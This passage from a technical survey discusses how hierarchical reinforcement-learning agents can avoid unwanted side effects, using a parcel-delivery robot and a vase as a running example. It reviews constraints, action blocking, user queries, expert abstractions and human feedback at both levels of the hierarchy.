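To turn this into a minimum, the designer can use $1 - c$ as the auxiliary reward and require it to total at least $1/(1-\gamma) - d$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $d = 0.1$, the minimum is 19.9. The result is still a constrained decision process, so existing learning algorithms for such problems apply.

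If the limit is $d = 0$, a worker that observes the vase will spare it even if the manager's state omits it. However, this limit may conflict with the manager's order. If the abstract model requires an exit in 4 steps and there is a vase in the hall, no policy can satisfy both constraints. The designer then has to relax the 4-step requirement or split the block.

A side-effect limit above zero can be misleading because it constrains an average. To make options easier to learn, Cipollone and colleagues relax their definition so that promises need to hold only on average over the states in which the agent enters a block. Suppose the designer averages the side-effect limit in the same way, and the hall contains a vase on one trip in ten. A worker that always goes straight through would break every vase in its path and still satisfy a limit of 0.1 broken vases per trip.

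Separate limits also can't enforce a budget that several options share. Suppose the owner accepts two scuffs on the skirting board per day and the robot makes ten trips a day. On each trip, the robot can take a shortcut that saves time but causes one scuff. A limit of one scuff per trip allows ten a day. A limit of zero rules out the two shortcuts that the owner would accept. A limit of 0.2 per trip allows an average of two a day, but if each trip independently has a 20% chance of a scuff, about 32% of days will have three or more.

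The manager can enforce the budget only if it tracks $b$, the number of scuffs still allowed. After each option, the worker reports any scuffs and the manager subtracts them from $b$. When $b$ reaches 0, the manager stops choosing the short cut. Tracking $b$ triples the number of manager states, since $b$ can be 2, 1 or 0, but it lets the manager save the short cuts for the trips where they help most. Cipollone and colleagues avoid constraints that span several blocks so that the agent can learn each option separately, and a shared budget gives up some of that independence.

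### Blocking a choice from outside

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and intercept its choices. In Abel and colleagues' scheme, a program written by a person checks each action before the environment receives it. If the program rejects the action, the agent stays in the same state and receives a large negative reward. In their example, a grid agent that tries to step into lava gets a reward of $-200$ or lower without falling in.

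The person needs only approximate knowledge of the task. Suppose their estimate of each action's optimal value is within $\beta$ of the truth, and they block every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate. Abel and colleagues prove that this rule never blocks an optimal action, and that every remaining action has a true value within $4\beta$ of the best. When there is a vase in the hall, the hall route is worth $-14$ and the other route is worth $-6$, so a person whose estimates are accurate to within 1.5 points would always block the hall.

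These results assume that the agent observes the full state. A manager that doesn't observe the vase can't predict when its choice of the hall will be rejected. Suppose there is a vase on one trip in ten and a rejected choice carries a penalty of 200. Even if the manager always switched to the side passage after a rejection, trying the hall first would average

$$0.9 \times (-4) + 0.1 \times (-200 - 6) = -24.2,$$

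so it learns never to try the hall. With no penalty, a manager that has one fixed choice per abstract state can get stuck in room A, choosing the hall again after every rejection. A smaller penalty and one bit of memory solve the problem. If the manager remembers the rejection, it can try the hall first and take the side passage only when necessary, which is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 18. The rejection then tells the manager what a vase sensor would have told it.

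### Careful and fast versions of an option

Limits and rejections protect the vase without letting the manager weigh it against anything else. If the manager observes whether a parcel is urgent and the worker doesn't, the manager needs options with different side effects to weigh urgency against damage.

The designer can train two workers for "go to B", a careful one with a side-effect limit of zero and a fast one with no limit. The careful worker takes the hall if it is empty and the side passage if the hall contains a vase. The fast worker always takes the hall. In this example, each step has a penalty of 1 for an ordinary parcel and 7 for an urgent one, and the vase has the usual penalty of 10.

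| Situation | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parcel, vase in the hall | −6 | −14 |
| Ordinary parcel, empty hall | −4 | −4 |
| Urgent parcel, vase in the hall | −42 | −38 |
| Urgent parcel, empty hall | −28 | −28 |

The manager does best to choose the careful worker for ordinary parcels and the fast one for urgent parcels, whether or not there is a vase. The agent as a whole therefore acts on a preference that depends on both urgency and the vase, although neither level observes both.

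This arrangement scales poorly with the number of kinds of damage. If the manager can allow or forbid each of ten kinds separately, every option has 1,024 versions. A single worker that takes the limits as input removes the need to train each version separately, but the manager still has to choose among them.

### Asking which features may change

The approaches so far require the designer to know that vases matter. Alternatively, the agent can ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. The agent treats every feature in the third group as locked until the user allows it to change. It uses a linear program to find the best policy that keeps all locked features at their initial values, and asks the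 user questions to find a better one.

In one of their examples, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and the robot can reach that door more quickly if it may move one of two boxes. There is also a third box and another door, but no optimal plan changes either of them, whatever the user allows. An algorithm called DomPolicies finds the features that are worth asking about:

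1. Plan as if the robot may change every unknown feature, and note which ones the plan changes.
2. Lock some of the noted features, plan again, and note any new ones.
3. Continue until there are no untried combinations of noted features.

In the office, the algorithm records four features: the carpet, the door and the two boxes. A pruning rule lets it skip 11 of their 16 combinations. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of relevant features, but there are often far fewer relevant features than unknown ones.

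A second algorithm, MMRQ-$k$, chooses which $k$ features to ask about if the agent may interrupt the user only once. It computes the regret of each possible question, the most value the agent could lose by asking it instead of the best alternative, and picks the question with the smallest regret.

Suppose the parcel robot's reward counts only steps. It can cross the hall in 4 steps and break the vase, cross the study in 5 and dirty a rug, or take the side passage in 6 and change nothing. It may ask the user about changing one object. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the user would have allowed it to break the vase but won't let it dirty the rug. It then takes 6 steps when it could have taken 4, a regret of 2. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the user would have allowed it only to dirty the rug. It then takes 6 steps when it could have taken 5, a regret of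 1. It therefore asks about the vase, because the worst-case regret is smaller.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets, where the robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty. MMRQ-$k$ found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. A greedy method often did as well when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ grew. The choice of method hardly mattered when the robot could ask about nearly every carpet.

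This version requires a safe policy to begin with, but the robot in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has none. It asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Suppose there are two routes, and both require opening the same door. One also dirties a rug, and the other also moves a box. The robot estimates a 50% chance that the user will allow it to open the door, and 60% for each of the other two changes. If it starts with one of the changes the user is more likely to allow, it asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the door, it asks 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. In worlds with 10 to 14 carpets, the paper's heuristics came close to the smallest possible number of questions and took far less computation than an exact solution.

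Both methods require the robot to start with a list of features that the user understands, and the 2018 version also requires a complete model of the world. A manager that searched for questions over its own abstract states would never ask about the vase, because no abstract plan changes it. A designer could instead run the search on the ground model before choosing $\phi$. A relevant feature that the user refuses to let the robot change is a good candidate for the manager's state. The other features are weaker candidates, because the robot may change the ones the user has freed and no optimal plan changes the irrelevant ones.

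This could keep the manager's state small, but, as with the best-action criteria, a dropped feature may start to matter if a route closes. Simplifying the model while searching for questions is less risky. Zhang and colleagues point out that this may make the questions less useful, but the robot remains safe if its final plan changes only features the user has allowed.

### Abstractions designed by experts

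People can also build the abstract model themselves. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, propose that experts use it to encode preferences that the task reward omits. Their method starts from an expert's $\phi$ and a small model of how the agent can move between abstract states. At each step, a planner finds the best path through this model and gives the worker the next abstract state as a subgoal. The worker receives a reward of 1 for reaching the final goal, plus a shaping term

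$$\gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

for each move from ground state $x$ to $x'$. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the value of the abstract state $\phi(x)$ in the expert's model, so the worker gets immediate feedback on its progress.

The tests used simulated worlds in which an agent moves continuously around walls, fetches keys and drags objects. One expert abstraction divided the world into grid cells. A coarser one recorded only which room the agent was in and which objects were near each other. With the grid, the agent generally learned faster than with four other methods. After training on simpler mazes, it solved over 90% of mazes with two or three walls without further training. After training with red and blue objects, it delivered green and yellow ones 60% of the time.

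With the room abstraction, the agent failed on the new colours, but it did much better when the expert also included the target object's position in the subgoal. Jewett and Saisubramanian also warn that a naive grid can merge the two sides of a locked door. The planner may then set a subgoal on the far side that the agent cannot reach. They corrected this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

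The experiments measured task completion, and a theorem in the paper raises doubts about whether the method can preserve preferences. Over a run of $T$ steps, the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0),$$

because everything in between cancels. In the experiments, $\Phi$ is minus the length of the remaining path, so it is zero at the goal. The total is then $-\Phi(x_0)$ for every route that reaches the goal. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that, with a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy, the worker ends up with a policy that is optimal for the task reward alone.

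They consider this an advantage, since training eventually overcomes the bias of even a very inaccurate abstract model. But training also overcomes a preference that exists only in the abstract model. Suppose an expert gives the hall a large penalty in that model. The planner sends the parcel robot towards the side passage, and the shaping rewards guide it that way at first. But with $\gamma = 0.95$, arriving through the hall in 4 steps is worth $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, while arriving through the side passage in 6 steps is worth $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. Given enough training, the worker ignores the subgoal and goes through the hall. To make the preference last, the designer has to put the penalty in the ground reward, limit the worker's side effects, or reward the worker separately for following subgoals.

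### Feedback at both levels

People can judge the agent's behaviour instead of designing the abstraction. A long run may be too long to judge reliably, but a hierarchy can divide it into parts. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study a manager that makes $H_h$ choices, each of which a worker carries out in $H_l$ steps. The person can assess at most $\max(H_h, H_l)$ steps at a time, although the whole run has $H_h H_l$. In their example, the manager chooses the arguments of an essay and the workers write them out, so a reader can judge the outline and each argument separately.

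If every choice by the manager corresponds to a known goal state that some worker policy always reaches, people who give numerical scores need to score only the workers' steps. The manager's reward for a choice is the sum of the scores its worker receives. Each worker also gets a bonus of at least $2H_hH_l$ for ending in the goal state, so that it doesn't earn high scores on the way and then leave the next worker in a bad position. With a standard learning algorithm for the workers, the total loss over $K$ runs, compared with the best policy that reaches these goals, grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per run falls about tenfold when the number of runs increases a hundredfold.

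If people only say which of two runs they prefer, judging the workers may not be enough. Comparing two trips through the hall, and separately two trips through the side passage, doesn't show which route people prefer. Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic way of learning the manager's policy from such comparisons, there is a problem in which no number of comparisons reduces the loss. In such cases, people also need to compare the manager's plans.

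These can take two forms. People can judge a plan as the current workers would carry it out, or as perfect workers would. Judging perfect workers takes less effort, because people don't have to keep track of what the current ones can do, but it introduces a bias. With $N_l$ comparisons of workers and $N_h$ comparisons of plans, the errors shrink at these rates:

| Feedback | Rate at which the error shrinks |
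|---|---|
| Workers, and plans with perfect workers | $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |
| Workers, and plans with current workers | $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |
| Workers only, where this is sufficient | $N_l^{-1/2}$ |

Halving the part of the error that depends on $N_l$ takes 16 times as many human comparisons of workers under the first arrangement and 4 times as many under the others. The bias also matters for side effects, because a person who imagines a perfect hall worker may picture it steering around the vase and rank the hall first, even if the current worker goes straight through.

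The guarantees don't cover a manager with missing features. Yan and Lipton's manager observes the full ground state, and the reward that they learn from comparisons is a weighted sum of known features. Let $f(\tau)$ be the vector of features for a run $\tau$, and $\theta$ the weights. The model predicts that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\theta \cdot (f(\tau_1) - f(\tau_2))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

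If two runs differ only in whether the vase breaks and no feature records this, the runs get the same score whatever the weights, and the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. Even if people choose the run with the intact vase every time, more data won't bring the prediction closer to their choices.

Some methods learn the manager's reward from comparisons without using human judgements. *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) learns such a reward because it doesn't change when the workers do, which makes the manager's training more stable. The agent succeeded in more than half of its attempts at several difficult simulated robot tasks. The researchers considered human feedback impractical to collect, so they generated the comparisons from the environment's sparse reward. If that reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase, the comparisons won't either.

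### Noticing what is missing

Most of these remedies require someone to notice that the vase matters and that the manager can't take it into account. The designer has to think of the vase before adding a variable, a cost estimate or a limit for it. An agent can ask about the vase only if its list of features includes the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues' box-pushing robot, for instance, can't ask about a rug that its model omits.

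General safeguards reduce this dependence. An impact penalty and Zhang and colleagues' rule that every unknown feature is locked can both discourage damage that nobody listed. Both protect only the features in the state the agent uses to compute them, so the designer has to apply them at the ground level. They can also be too strict. If every route to room B changes something the user hasn't mentioned, a robot that follows the locking rule can't deliver the parcel without asking.

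A designer can also run the separation test in reverse, starting from the records instead of a list of preferences. A program collects pairs of real or simulated runs that left the manager with identical records, and a person watches both runs in full. If the person clearly prefers one, the manager is missing a distinction. Recognising damage in a run is easier than predicting it. If 2% of such pairs differ in a way that people mind, a random sample of 150 pairs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

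The sample can still miss rare kinds of damage, and the method depends on what the person can watch. If the only cameras are in rooms A and B, the two recordings will look the same whether or not the robot broke a vase in the hall.
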